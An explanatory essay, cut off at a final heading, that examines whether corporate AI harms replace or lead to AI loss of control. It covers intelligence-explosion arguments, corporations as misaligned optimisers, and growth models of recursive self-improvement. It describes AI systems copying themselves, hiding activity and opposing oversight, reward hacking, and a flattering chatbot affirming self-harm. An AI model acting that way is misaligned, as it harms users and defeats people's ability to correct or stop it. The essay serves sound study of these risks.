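# Corporate AI harms and the loss-of-control scenario: whether one replaces the other or leads to it

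## What are the two dangers, and what is in dispute?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) describe two dangers that look different. The first is corporate AI harm, meaning damage that follows from how a company builds, sells or uses AI. For example, a company whose chatbot brings in more money the longer people talk to it tunes the chatbot to flatter them and hold their attention, and some users come to harm. The second is loss of control, as when an AI system copies itself, conceals its activity and carries on with a task that nobody wants done, and no company can switch it off, including the one that built it. People disagree about whether these are really one danger, whether corporate harms lead to loss of control, and whether discussion of one displaces discussion of the other.

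Chatbots may already have contributed to deaths. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists three suicides between 2023 and 2025 in which a chatbot allegedly played a part, and notes the wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, OpenAI's checks in April 2025 reportedly missed how strongly its model GPT-4o flattered people, and the model affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Neither account shows that the pursuit of engagement caused the harm, since a company can also release a flattering model through carelessness.

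A machine that nobody can switch off remains hypothetical. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by a large group of experts, some researchers find even human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. To escape control, a system would need all three of the following at once: abilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. People decide how AI is deployed, and many of them work for companies, which is one reason the two dangers are hard to separate.

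### Superintelligence and Good's argument

Fear of the uncontrollable machine usually rests on the idea of superintelligence, a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets the bar higher still: at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. The classic argument that machines could get there quickly comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. He made it in 1965, in three steps:

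1. Suppose that someone builds an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

In this process, now called recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation leaves out this proviso, but an extract from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on the reading service Bookmate includes it. Good was still hopeful. *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, on organism.earth,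 includes his claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and his forecast that one would probably exist within the twentieth century.

The forecast failed, which does not refute the argument, since the argument sets no date. Its weak point is the size of each step. A machine that can design a slightly better machine will not set off an explosion if every further improvement is much harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as a question about returns on investment and illustrated it with a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron gives rise to. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows exponentially. If k instead stands for the further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible, the futures divide as follows:

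- With k below 1 there is a "fizzle". Suppose that an amount of work w on self-improvement returns only log(w), and that the AI reinvests the gain. The returns run log(w), log(w + log(w)), log(w + log(w + log(w))) and so on. For w = 1,000, with natural logarithms, that is 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so progress stalls almost at once.
- With k slightly above 1 there is "combustion". AI speeds up the whole economy, no single system contributes more than a sliver of the progress, and people have some chance to react.
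- With k far above 1 there is an "explosion". One system improves its own software, or buys or steals more hardware, and pulls ahead before anyone can respond.

A small difference in k can greatly change how fast a reactor's output grows. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few of the neutrons arrive late. If k had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons released immediately, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to do Fermi's kind of calculation for it, and he did not offer the reactor as evidence about minds. The comparison does show that "runaway" AI has to mean AI whose power grows, through its own activity, faster than people can check or reverse.

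Chalmers's version of Good's argument concludes that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", which he lists as disasters, disinclination and active prevention. The last two are matters of choice, so even if the argument is sound, companies and other institutions that decide whether to build the next machine could still affect whether superintelligence comes.

### Misalignment and proxy objectives

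The worry about harm depends on misalignment, an idea that Good's three steps do not include. Misalignment is a gap between the goals a system pursues and the goals its makers or society want it to pursue. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on the subject, attributed the danger to indifference rather than malice, because humans need scarce resources to survive and a powerful AI might use the same resources for something else.

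Such gaps arise easily because nobody can train a system directly on what they want. Engineers instead train it on a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in such as clicks, profit or a score. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but did not make the answers right more often. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. A system can also learn the wrong lesson even when the score measures what the designers want. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

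People can also pursue a bad measure. Chin and colleagues give the example of the American bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded staff for the number of additional accounts customers opened, as a stand-in for good business. Employees set up numerous fake accounts. The argument over corporations begins with this similarity between the bank and an AI model that pursues a bad measure.

### Two meanings of "loss of control"

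Lawmakers already use the phrase "loss of control". *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) lists the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 among the policies that address it. But *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares definitions of the phrase and finds no common one.

Loss of control is usually defined by people's ability to constrain the AI. A report from the research organisation RAND, quoted by Chin and colleagues, describes it as a situation in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The EU's code of practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses the more practical test of whether humans can still reliably direct, modify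 or shut down the model. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

Oversight of AI can fail even when the AI does not resist it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes two kinds of loss of control. In active loss, AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight. Passive loss occurs when people hand over important decisions, because competitors are doing so or because they trust the system, until the decisions become too complex or opaque to supervise. The *International AI Safety Report* covers only active cases in its chapter, while the Singapore Consensus counts both, so its definition includes loss of control caused by ordinary business pressure.

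Chin and colleagues go further and start from the person instead of the machine. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Their example is a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook, which shows that command over things does not guarantee getting what one wants. Control in this sense requires four things: the ability to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and an organisation whose parts work in compatible directions.

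By that standard, people can lose control to AI far below superintelligence, and many have. Between 2013 and 2019, Dutch authorities used software to pick out "high-risk" benefit claimants, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Those families could no longer reach ordinary goals, though the software did not escape anyone's control or gain power of its own. Chin and colleagues make the general point that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it.

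Part of the dispute is about words. Two people could agree on every fact about a chatbot that drew a user into self-harm and still disagree about whether to call it a loss of control. Chin and colleagues propose asking who has lost control, and at what level. They show why the level matters with the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments but sank when the iceberg opened five. Definitions can't settle the factual question of whether many small losses of control add up to a large one or society absorbs them.

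The broad sense of "loss of control" is of little use in an emergency because it covers both minor failures and human extinction. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date", and notes that a chatbot slipping past one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) keeps the narrow definition because catastrophic cases call for a different kind of response. That seems right for emergency planning, but it works less well for asking how corporate harm relates to the machine scenario, because it separates the two by definition. A definition that doesn't assume an answer would be that loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or redirect what AI systems do, or can no longer reach their own goals because of them. Anyone using this definition would need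 to state the scale each time, from one person to all of humanity.

### "Precede" and "displace"

If the claim that corporate harm precedes loss of control means only that it comes earlier, it is almost certainly true but uninformative, since companies were selling chatbots before anyone had a machine that could escape their control. The stronger claim is that what companies do now makes a later loss of control more likely, for instance because they skip safety work or hand decisions to systems that nobody can supervise. One test is whether preventing the corporate harm would also lower the later risk. A shared cause could be mistaken for a causal link, because the same commercial pressure might produce both a manipulative chatbot and, years later, an uncontrollable machine, even if the chatbot contributed nothing to the machine. The breaches by AI agents in 2026 have given the question practical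 importance.

"Displace" is also ambiguous. It can mean that corporate harm makes the machine scenario redundant, because an accurate account of what corporations do leaves nothing for that scenario to explain. This is a claim about the dangers themselves. It can also mean that one danger crowds the other out of newspapers, budgets and parliaments, which is a claim about the people who worry about them. Either claim could be true without the other, since a well-founded fear can still take up attention that another problem needs. Each danger could also crowd out the other.

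Academic authors have mostly treated the two dangers as separate. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 papers and sorted the risks into 13 categories, with "control" listed apart from "power" and "economy". It recorded how scholars describe risks but did not judge whether the descriptions are sound. One of the worries it collected spans these categories, namely that companies run largely by AI might compete with one another beyond human control.

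### Three views

On the identity view, corporations already are the runaway AI, so the machine scenario adds little. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in 2017 that machines without remorse or insight, capable of destroying the world, already exist, and "we just call them corporations" (quoted in the blog post *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley*). The novelist Charles Stross gave a talk the same year about "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations" (excerpted by Tim B. in *Notes from Charles Stross, “Dude, you broke the future,” talk*).

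According to the pathway view, loss of control would happen step by step through companies. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe competition that pushes corporations to put profit over safety, automate human labour and come to depend on AI systems. The result might be an AI takeover or gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit without a takeover.

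The separate-danger view is that superintelligence would be dangerous whoever built it, and that it differs in kind from anything a corporation does. Scott Alexander's reply to Chiang, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), compared the identity view to arguing that stars are the real fusion power plants because the two resemble each other, and that nobody will ever build a fusion plant.

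The pathway and separate-danger views are compatible, because the first is about how people might come to build an uncontrollable machine and the second is about the danger they would then face. Hendrycks and colleagues hold something like both, since they list "rogue AIs" as a separate source of risk, alongside competition and organisational accidents. The two views would conflict only if someone added that a superintelligence from a public laboratory, free of commercial pressure, would be safe.

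The identity and separate-danger views contradict each other on whether the machine scenario adds a danger beyond corporate harms. People on both sides can still accept that corporations resemble misaligned machines.

The identity view is compatible with the pathway view only in its weaker form. If corporations already are the runaway AI, there is no later loss of control for them to lead to. But someone who claims only that corporations are slow optimisers with a bad proxy can consistently add that they are now building fast ones.

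## Is a corporation already a superintelligence with the wrong goals?

The identity view holds that corporations are intelligent enough to count as the runaway machine and that they pursue the wrong goals. The writers who popularized this view argued mainly about the goals and wrote much less about intelligence, although the comparison with superintelligence depends equally on both.

### Corporations as slow AI

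In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, Stross described corporations as artificial intelligences invented somewhere between 1553 and 1844. In 1844 the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which let anyone register a company for a fee. Founders had previously needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. A registered company is a legal person. It has goals, and it can replace anyone who works for it, increasingly with software.

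Stross borrowed the paperclip maximiser from writers on AI. It is an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can improve itself but can't change its goal, so it ends up turning all the metal in the solar system into paperclips, whatever that does to people. Stross thought every company has an overt goal, such as making cars or selling life insurance, and a hidden goal, revenue, that is its version of paperclips. A company that earns too little goes bust, or a bigger one buys it. Companies usually earn revenue by selling their product, but sometimes they change the world around them to secure it. Car makers, for example, lobbied for laws that favoured cars over buses and trams.

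The car industry example also shows a weakness in Stross's comparison. He conceded that the industry isn't a pure paperclip maximiser in isolation, and that one has to add the oil, road-building and insurance businesses. Together they form an "ecosystem" that kills around 1.25 million people a year. A single company can look like an agent because it is a legal person with a board and a plan. The ecosystem has none of these, and the worst harm in the example comes from many firms and governments acting separately.

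*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from Elon Musk's story of an AI assigned to pick strawberries that ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that such a machine could solve problems beyond any human and yet never stop to consider whether its plan was a good idea. He called the missing ability "insight" and argued that corporations lack it too. The people who run them may have insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. Governments normally make up for this with regulation, but the internet had hardly any. One of his examples was Uber, which persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings.

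Chiang concluded that technologists picture superintelligence as unchecked capitalism because that is what they know. He thought their fears were probably sincere but the threat wasn't real. He worried far more about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, also compares corporations with AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), but he draws nearly the opposite lesson. In a *Financial Times* column reprinted by the NZ Herald, he described the fossil fuel industry to John Thornhill as an AI system. People gave the industry a fixed objective, profit, and Russell said it "has outwitted the rest of the human race". He takes this as a warning about machines. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he criticises what he calls the standard model, in which people fix an objective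 and let the machine find the means, and he counts corporate profit maximisation as part of the same tradition. He argues that outside the laboratory people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly. A summary of his BBC lectures, *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, quotes him as saying that he doesn't blame the companies, since "we're the ones who wrote the rules".

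The fossil fuel industry is a good example of a bad objective but a weaker example of superior intelligence. Some oil companies paid for campaigns that cast doubt on climate science, but they also had a product that nearly everyone wanted. State-owned companies, which don't exist mainly to enrich shareholders, pump more than half of the world's oil. Ordinary demand explains much of the industry's success without the industry having outwitted anyone.

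### What the resemblance can prove

The comparison has remained popular. Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, borrowed it from Stross and applied it to the future of learning. But people use it to support incompatible conclusions. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has heard some people say that corporations are a threat and need much tighter control. Others tell him that corporations have made humanity far richer with fairly small side effects, so superintelligence should be nothing to fear. Still others hope that the way societies control companies can teach us how to control AI. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* is optimistic, saying that corporations are "sociopaths" that have done great damage but that they have also been a great force for good.

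So we need other evidence to settle whether AI is dangerous. In his Slate Star Codex reply to Chiang, Scott Alexander accepted the likeness between corporations and future AI systems. He called both "non-human optimizers" and expected both to ignore human values that they have no incentive to serve. His fusion-plant comparison attacked only the inference that AI must therefore be harmless. If Chiang is right that single-minded pursuit of a goal makes companies dangerous, a smarter and faster entity with the same trait would presumably be dangerous too.

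Even if Chiang is right that technology billionaires are projecting their own behavior onto AI, AI might be dangerous. Alexander also pointed out that the worry came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky before the billionaires took it up, and Good's argument is decades older than Facebook.

Insight also may not change what a system does. Alexander's example was Facebook, which "knows" that people value meaningful offline friendships because the people in it know this, but has no incentive to act on the knowledge. A strawberry-picking machine could likewise understand that nobody wanted a planet of strawberries and carry on, because its goal was strawberries.

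Chiang did make one argument about the machines themselves. He said the idea of superintelligence is so vague that it could take almost any form, including a mathematician that spends all its time on obscure theorems. Commenters on Alexander's post replied that if any form is possible, there is no reason to expect most of them to be safe, and that one harmless mathematician would not stop somebody else from building a dangerous machine. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports that Chiang later went further, arguing that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more one examines its assumptions. The identity view needs this kind of argument, which has nothing to do with corporations.

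Stross was more careful on this point. He used the history of companies mainly as a guide to how AI would behave, which doesn't require AI to be harmless. He did dismiss the singularity, the idea that self-improving AI will transform the world, as a religious story in disguise, and he saw little sign that human-like, self-directed AI would arrive soon. Both men were writing in 2017, before companies sold AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so their doubts about self-directed machines are now less persuasive than their comparison between companies and AI.

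### Do corporations maximise profit?

Real companies are less single-minded than a paperclip maximiser, which pursues one goal relentlessly. Managers often settle for a result that is good enough, which economists call satisficing, and they look after their own pay, careers and reputations as well as the owners' money. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a reference page by Yudkowsky, gives the example of an executive who passes up a gain for the company because he fears personal legal liability. The people in a firm have different aims, so the firm as a whole may not pursue any goal consistently.

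American law doesn't plainly require corporations to maximise shareholder returns, though their critics often say it does. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919), a Michigan court did tell Henry Ford that a business exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. But courts seldom second-guess directors who act in good faith, and in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) the Supreme Court said that corporate law does not require for-profit companies to put profit above everything else.

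This is the biggest problem for Russell's version, because he says people have instructed corporations to maximise shareholder returns. Stross's version relies on competition instead of law. Companies that don't bring in money disappear, whatever the statutes say. But a company can survive without maximising revenue, and one with few rivals can pursue other goals. The three writers also disagree about what corporations maximise. Stross says it is revenue, Russell says shareholder returns, and Chiang says growth and market share.

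Even so, most companies give great weight to money, which is a poor proxy objective for what people want, just as new accounts were at Wells Fargo. That is enough to make a company misaligned in the sense this debate needs. But companies aren't special in this respect. Alexander observed that politics selects for electability as relentlessly as capitalism selects for money. Churches, unions and government departments also own property, sign contracts and pursue aims that differ from those of their members. If corporations already count as runaway AI, these organisations probably do too.

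### Three kinds of superintelligence

The claim about intelligence is easier to test. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which AISafety.info applies to corporations, distinguishes three ways in which a system could be superintelligent:

- Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Companies don't have it, because their staff think at human speed.
- Collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a whole that far outperforms anything that exists today. Corporations come closest to this kind, but Bostrom keeps the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than current human groups.
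- Quality superintelligence thinks better, in the way that people think better than other animals, and not merely faster or in greater numbers. A company of human beings has only human-quality thoughts to work with.

Miles reached a similar verdict by asking how a company combines the abilities of its staff. One way is specialisation. No single engineer could design a rocket as good as SpaceX's, because nobody is expert enough in all of engines, aerodynamics, structures and electronics. Arbital makes the same point with Boeing and passenger aircraft. Specialisation gives a company broader expertise than any one person has, but its knowledge of engines is still limited by the ability of its engine designers.

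Some tasks don't divide up in this way. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010. The company could pick its best player, but it would not play much better than that person, and it would lose to the world champion. When Garry Kasparov played chess against a large crowd cooperating over the internet, he won. Both Miles and Yudkowsky think business strategy is more like chess or Go than like aircraft design. Yudkowsky adds that companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee.

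One chess game is weak evidence for such a general claim. Groups can beat individuals at some kinds of judgement, and Arbital itself makes an exception for prediction markets, in which staff bet on future events and the odds combine what they know. But very few companies use them. *The UFAI among us*, an earlier forum post whose title refers to "unfriendly AI", also described corporations as AI systems built out of people, but judged them poor ones because hierarchies pass orders down well but are bad at passing information up.

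### The best of a thousand ideas

A company can also ask many people for ideas and keep the best. Miles built a simple model of this. Suppose that the quality of one person's idea follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. About two-thirds of ideas then score between 80 and 120. If N people each have one idea, independently of one another, the expected quality of the best is

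100 + 20 × e(N),

where e(N) is the average of the largest of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two people e(N) is 0.564, for a hundred it is 2.51, for a thousand 3.24, and for the 8 billion people on Earth about 6.4.

| Number of people | Expected best idea | Figure spoken in Miles's video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 107 |
| 100 | 150 | about 125 |
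| 1,000 | 165 | about 135 |
| 8 billion | about 228 | none |

Miles's spoken figures are too low for the distribution he describes, and would fit a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 12 instead of 20. The corrected figures make corporations look more capable, since a thousand people gain almost twice as much over a single person as he said. His main point still holds, because the gains slow down sharply with either set of numbers.

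They slow down because good ideas become rarer much faster than they become better. In this model, about one idea in 44 reaches 140, one in 740 reaches 160, one in 32,000 reaches 180 and one in 3.5 million reaches 200. To go from 140 to 160, a company has to ask about 17 times as many people. Reaching 180 takes another 43 times as many, and reaching 200 takes 110 times as many again. Hiring can't keep up for long. Even Walmart, the largest private employer, has only about two million staff, or roughly one in four thousand of the world's people.

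Real companies do worse than the model, as Miles noted, because colleagues tend to have read the same reports, gone to the same universities and formed similar ideas. If the correlation between any two people's ideas is 0.5, the expected best idea from a thousand people falls from 165 to about 146, which fewer than sixty independent thinkers could match. With the same correlation, all of humanity would reach 191 instead of 228.

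Someone also has to recognise the best idea. If a manager's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and the thousand ideas are again independent, the manager's pick will have an expected quality of only 132. An idea may also be too good for anyone to see its merit. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a move that a commentator took for a mistake but that helped it win the game. A committee of Go players would probably have rejected that move. A company can sometimes avoid this problem by testing an idea, but testing a rocket design may destroy the rocket.

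A general AI would also need some way to tell good ideas from bad, so Miles was too quick to say that it would not have these limits. AlphaGo could learn from an enormous number of practice games because Go has a clear winner, but the results of a business plan are slower and less certain. The model establishes only that a company that relies on human ideas can never do better than the best idea one of its people has had, and that a machine need not have that ceiling.

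### Speed

Large organisations get a lot of work done in a given time (high throughput) but are slow to react (high latency). Miles explained the difference with two ways of sending data. A disk in the post carries a huge amount but takes days to arrive, while an old dial-up connection starts delivering at once but sends data slowly.

Companies can raise their throughput by hiring. Ten people can add up a thousand numbers by taking a hundred each. But extra staff don't speed up tasks whose steps depend on one another, such as a simulation, where nobody can calculate the second half until the first half is finished. Most work lies somewhere in between. A company also has to wait for its people to read, meet and decide, so it often reacts more slowly than one person would. Miles thought this was a large part of why corporations are fairly controllable, since even governments can sometimes move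 fast enough to deal with them. Software could have both high throughput and low latency.

A corporation is not a superintelligence, if that means outperforming the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. It is superhuman at large projects that many people can share, about as good as its best person at many other tasks, and slower than a person at reacting. Corporations can still do harm, since a tobacco company doesn't need a brilliant strategy to sell cigarettes. But the loss-of-control scenario still needs its own explanation, because it involves a system with abilities that no company has.

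### Does the case for AI catastrophe condemn corporations too?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, turned the comparison into a test of the argument for existential risk, or "x-risk", the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. She set out the argument in three steps:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, those systems will probably be goal-directed.
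2. Their goals will probably be so bad that, from a human point of view, achieving them would be about as bad as an empty universe.
3. A set of such systems could take control of the future, either quickly or by gathering power over time.

Grace then replaced "AI systems" with "corporations" in the argument. Companies have economic reasons to be goal-directed. Nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals that people want, and a company that only maximises revenue might serve society until it had enough influence to do blatant harm. Companies are also more capable than any individual, and they gather resources. A few details don't carry over, such as the parts about machine training, but Grace thought these inessential. The conclusion would be that corporations are likely to destroy everything of value. Companies do cause real problems, but hardly anyone believes that conclusion, so the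 argument seems to prove too much.

Grace named several obvious reasons why companies have not destroyed the world. They consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent, and they may not be clever or coherent enough to do so. She argued that the case for AI catastrophe must therefore include these reasons as premises and show that AI differs in these respects. She thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern but saw no reason to call it overwhelmingly likely.

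The premise about coherence is the least certain. Grace doubted that a useful AI system must pursue its goal by every available means. She imagined systems that try to maximize Walmart's profits as a person with that job would, by planning and forecasting, without inventing technology to manipulate everyone's brains. If AI systems turn out like that, they may be no more single-minded than the companies that use them.

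In a reply to Grace, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein argued that corporations and AI systems differ in how powerful they can become. A corporation has no clear way of becoming more powerful than the whole of humanity, they argued, because it contains a small share of the world's people, who agree only in part about what they want and are hard to coordinate. They argued that AI systems have no such limit, and that people will keep building more capable ones until some could overpower humanity. This changes the argument that Grace attacked. She had defined superhuman AI as somewhat more capable than the most capable human, a definition that a good company arguably meets. Jenner and Treutlein are concerned with AI that comes much later.

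People may also get better at controlling AI, and may use some AI systems to keep others in check. A reader of the reply made this argument by pointing out that the conquest of the Inca Empire started with just 168 Spanish soldiers. A modern soldier is far deadlier than any of them, yet no single soldier can take over even a small city now, because other people have modern weapons too. One of the reply's authors answered that they expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it, but agreed that much depends on whether AI can be trusted to help supervise AI. The history of corporations can't settle this, because no company has ever had staff who improved so quickly.

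Yudkowsky's Arbital page lists several ways a paperclip maximiser would differ from a corporation. It could rewrite its basic algorithms, whereas a company can't redesign its employees' brains. It could think much faster than people, use more computing power to enlarge a single mind instead of adding more small ones, and run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. If it improved quickly enough, a two-month lead over the next AI project could become overwhelming. It would also be willing to kill everyone, whereas even a tobacco company's employees might object to a plan that would kill them.

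Some of these differences are better supported than others. Running fast and being easy to copy are ordinary properties of software. Perfect cooperation between copies is a guess, and so is the overwhelming lead, which depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. The willingness to kill everyone is part of the definition of a paperclip maximiser, so that example can't show that real AI systems would have it. Still, Yudkowsky answers Grace's challenge in the form she asked for, by naming the properties that would make AI more dangerous than a company. A defender of the identity view would have to argue that AI systems will never acquire those properties, or will acquire them too slowly to matter.

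### What restrains a firm

Both replies to Grace rely on the idea that something holds corporations back. Several restraints work together, and each of them has failed at times:

- Staff can refuse. Directors, managers and shareholders are human beings too, and few would knowingly help to destroy the world they live in. They are much less likely to refuse when the harm is slow or falls on strangers, as the history of the tobacco industry shows.
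- Customers can leave, and so can suppliers and other partners that a company needs. This works badly where there is nowhere else to go. Chiang complained in 2017 that it was almost impossible to run a business online without Google.
- Companies are slow. They have to act through people who need time to discuss and decide, which gives regulators, journalists and courts time to respond.
- Rivals are about as capable. A company faces other companies of its own size, alliances of larger ones, and governments, all of which think at the same speed as it does. Rivalry limits any one firm's power, although it can also push all of them to cut the same corners.
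- The law reaches individuals. An executive who had a competitor murdered would face prison personally, while most of the benefit would go to the shareholders. Penalties are a weaker deterrent when the company pays them, or when the industry has helped to write the rules.

Most of these restraints exist because companies consist of people, and Miles explicitly assumed that companies use no AI. This kept the comparison simple, since a company that uses AI is partly the thing he was comparing it with. His conclusion that corporations are slow and fairly controllable therefore applies to firms run by people. It may not apply to a firm that uses AI to improve itself, or to one that has replaced the staff who could have refused.

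## Could the thing that improves itself be a company?

Companies look more like runaway machines if we count their computers as part of them. The researcher Sebastian Benthall made this argument in late 2012 on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about superintelligence. He agreed that a self-improving intelligence with the wrong goals would be dangerous, but he thought many organisations already fit that description.

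### Benthall's argument

In the standard argument as Benthall understood it, a sufficiently smart machine goes after computing power and other resources to become smarter still, and its goals will probably be unfriendly unless people take precautions. He argued that organisations already fit this description:

1. An organisation is a group of people who coordinate with one another, together with the information technology they use.
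2. Organisations are intelligent. Economists routinely model them as having preferences, and they are good at getting what they prefer.
3. The fair test of intelligence is how well something performs the skills that its own goals require. By that test, many organisations are far better than any individual.
4. Organisations already spend money on becoming smarter. They hire analysts, buy computing power and pay for AI research.
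5. The self-improving agent in the standard argument therefore already exists, and if its motives are very unlike human ones, people should worry about it now.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise. A company that relies on human ideas can't do better than the best idea its people have had, but that limit disappears if its computers can also produce ideas, which they seldom could in 2012.

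The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion is weaker. Better accounting software makes a company a little smarter, but it doesn't help anyone write the next version. A runaway process needs improvements that make further improvements easier, and most of what companies buy doesn't do that, with the obvious exception of AI research.

### Skulls and warehouses

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, had already told Benthall why he didn't count organisations as potential superintelligences. He reserved the word for something at least as good as people at nearly every skill, including composing music, proving theorems and manipulating others. An oil company is better than anyone at drilling wells but doesn't write good novels. Organisations also consist of people, whose brain size is limited by their skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

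Benthall replied that a company with no use for music loses nothing by being bad at it. He also argued that skull size doesn't limit organisations, because many own warehouses full of computers as well as employing people. He added that some are good at AI research or can pay others to do it. Muehlhauser answered that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals efficiently across many domains, so power in one domain isn't enough.

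One commenter asked what an organisation would do if it suddenly needed to play the flute well, and the obvious answer was to hire a flautist. Companies can acquire many skills this way, which supports Benthall's argument, but they can only hire for skills that somebody already has. Muehlhauser's warehouse-sized AI might have skills that no person has, and a company could get those only by building or buying such a machine.

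Other commenters brought up diminishing returns. Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West had studied more than 23,000 publicly traded companies and found that profit per employee falls as the number of employees grows. Cities, by contrast, become more productive per person as they grow. If bigger companies get less out of each person, hiring is unlikely to lead to runaway self-improvement.

This is good evidence against growth through hiring, but weaker evidence against growth through computers. One commenter pointed out that large databases can spread over hundreds of thousands of machines with little loss of efficiency, although not every problem splits up that easily. Another noted that diminishing returns don't rule out exponential growth, since humanity has had them for centuries and has still grown enormously richer. The participants largely agreed that organisations improve themselves,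 but disagreed about whether the process stops far below what an AI could reach, which is Yudkowsky's question about returns on self-improvement.

### A simple model of the loop

A small model makes the disagreement more precise. Let A be the capability of a company's AI, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Suppose that

proportional growth rate of A = k × R^a × A^(−b).

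Here k is a constant that sets the overall speed (it isn't the k in Yudkowsky's reactor comparison). The exponent a measures how much it helps to add research effort. It is probably below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for the same computers. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as AI gets better.

If the research staff stays the same size, R is constant and progress slows. With b = 0.5, each doubling of A takes 41% longer than the last, because 2^0.5 is 1.41. Once AI does the research, R rises with A. If R is proportional to A, the growth rate becomes a constant times A^(a−b), so progress speeds up if a is larger than b and slows if a is smaller. The table compares three cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

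| Who does the research | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed human staff, b = 0.5 | 41% longer | 23 years | 75 years |
| AI, a = 0.35 and b = 0.5 | 11% longer | 2.5 years | 17 years |
| AI, a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 | 7% shorter | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |

These exponents are only illustrations. In the last case, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many would fit into about 15 years. This is what an explosion means mathematically, though real companies would run out of chips or electricity first. An explosion need not be sudden, since the tenth doubling, which completes a thousandfold improvement, still takes about half a year. The middle case never explodes, but it completes ten doublings more than four times as fast as the fixed human staff, so people might fail to keep up with it even though it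 is slowing down.

A company can also create this feedback loop through revenue, which is closer to what Benthall had in mind. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more researchers and chips. This loop is weaker if revenue lags behind capability. If R grows only as the square root of A, for example, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, even with a = 0.6. Handing the research to AI matters because it ties R more closely to A.

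### Has AI sped up AI research?

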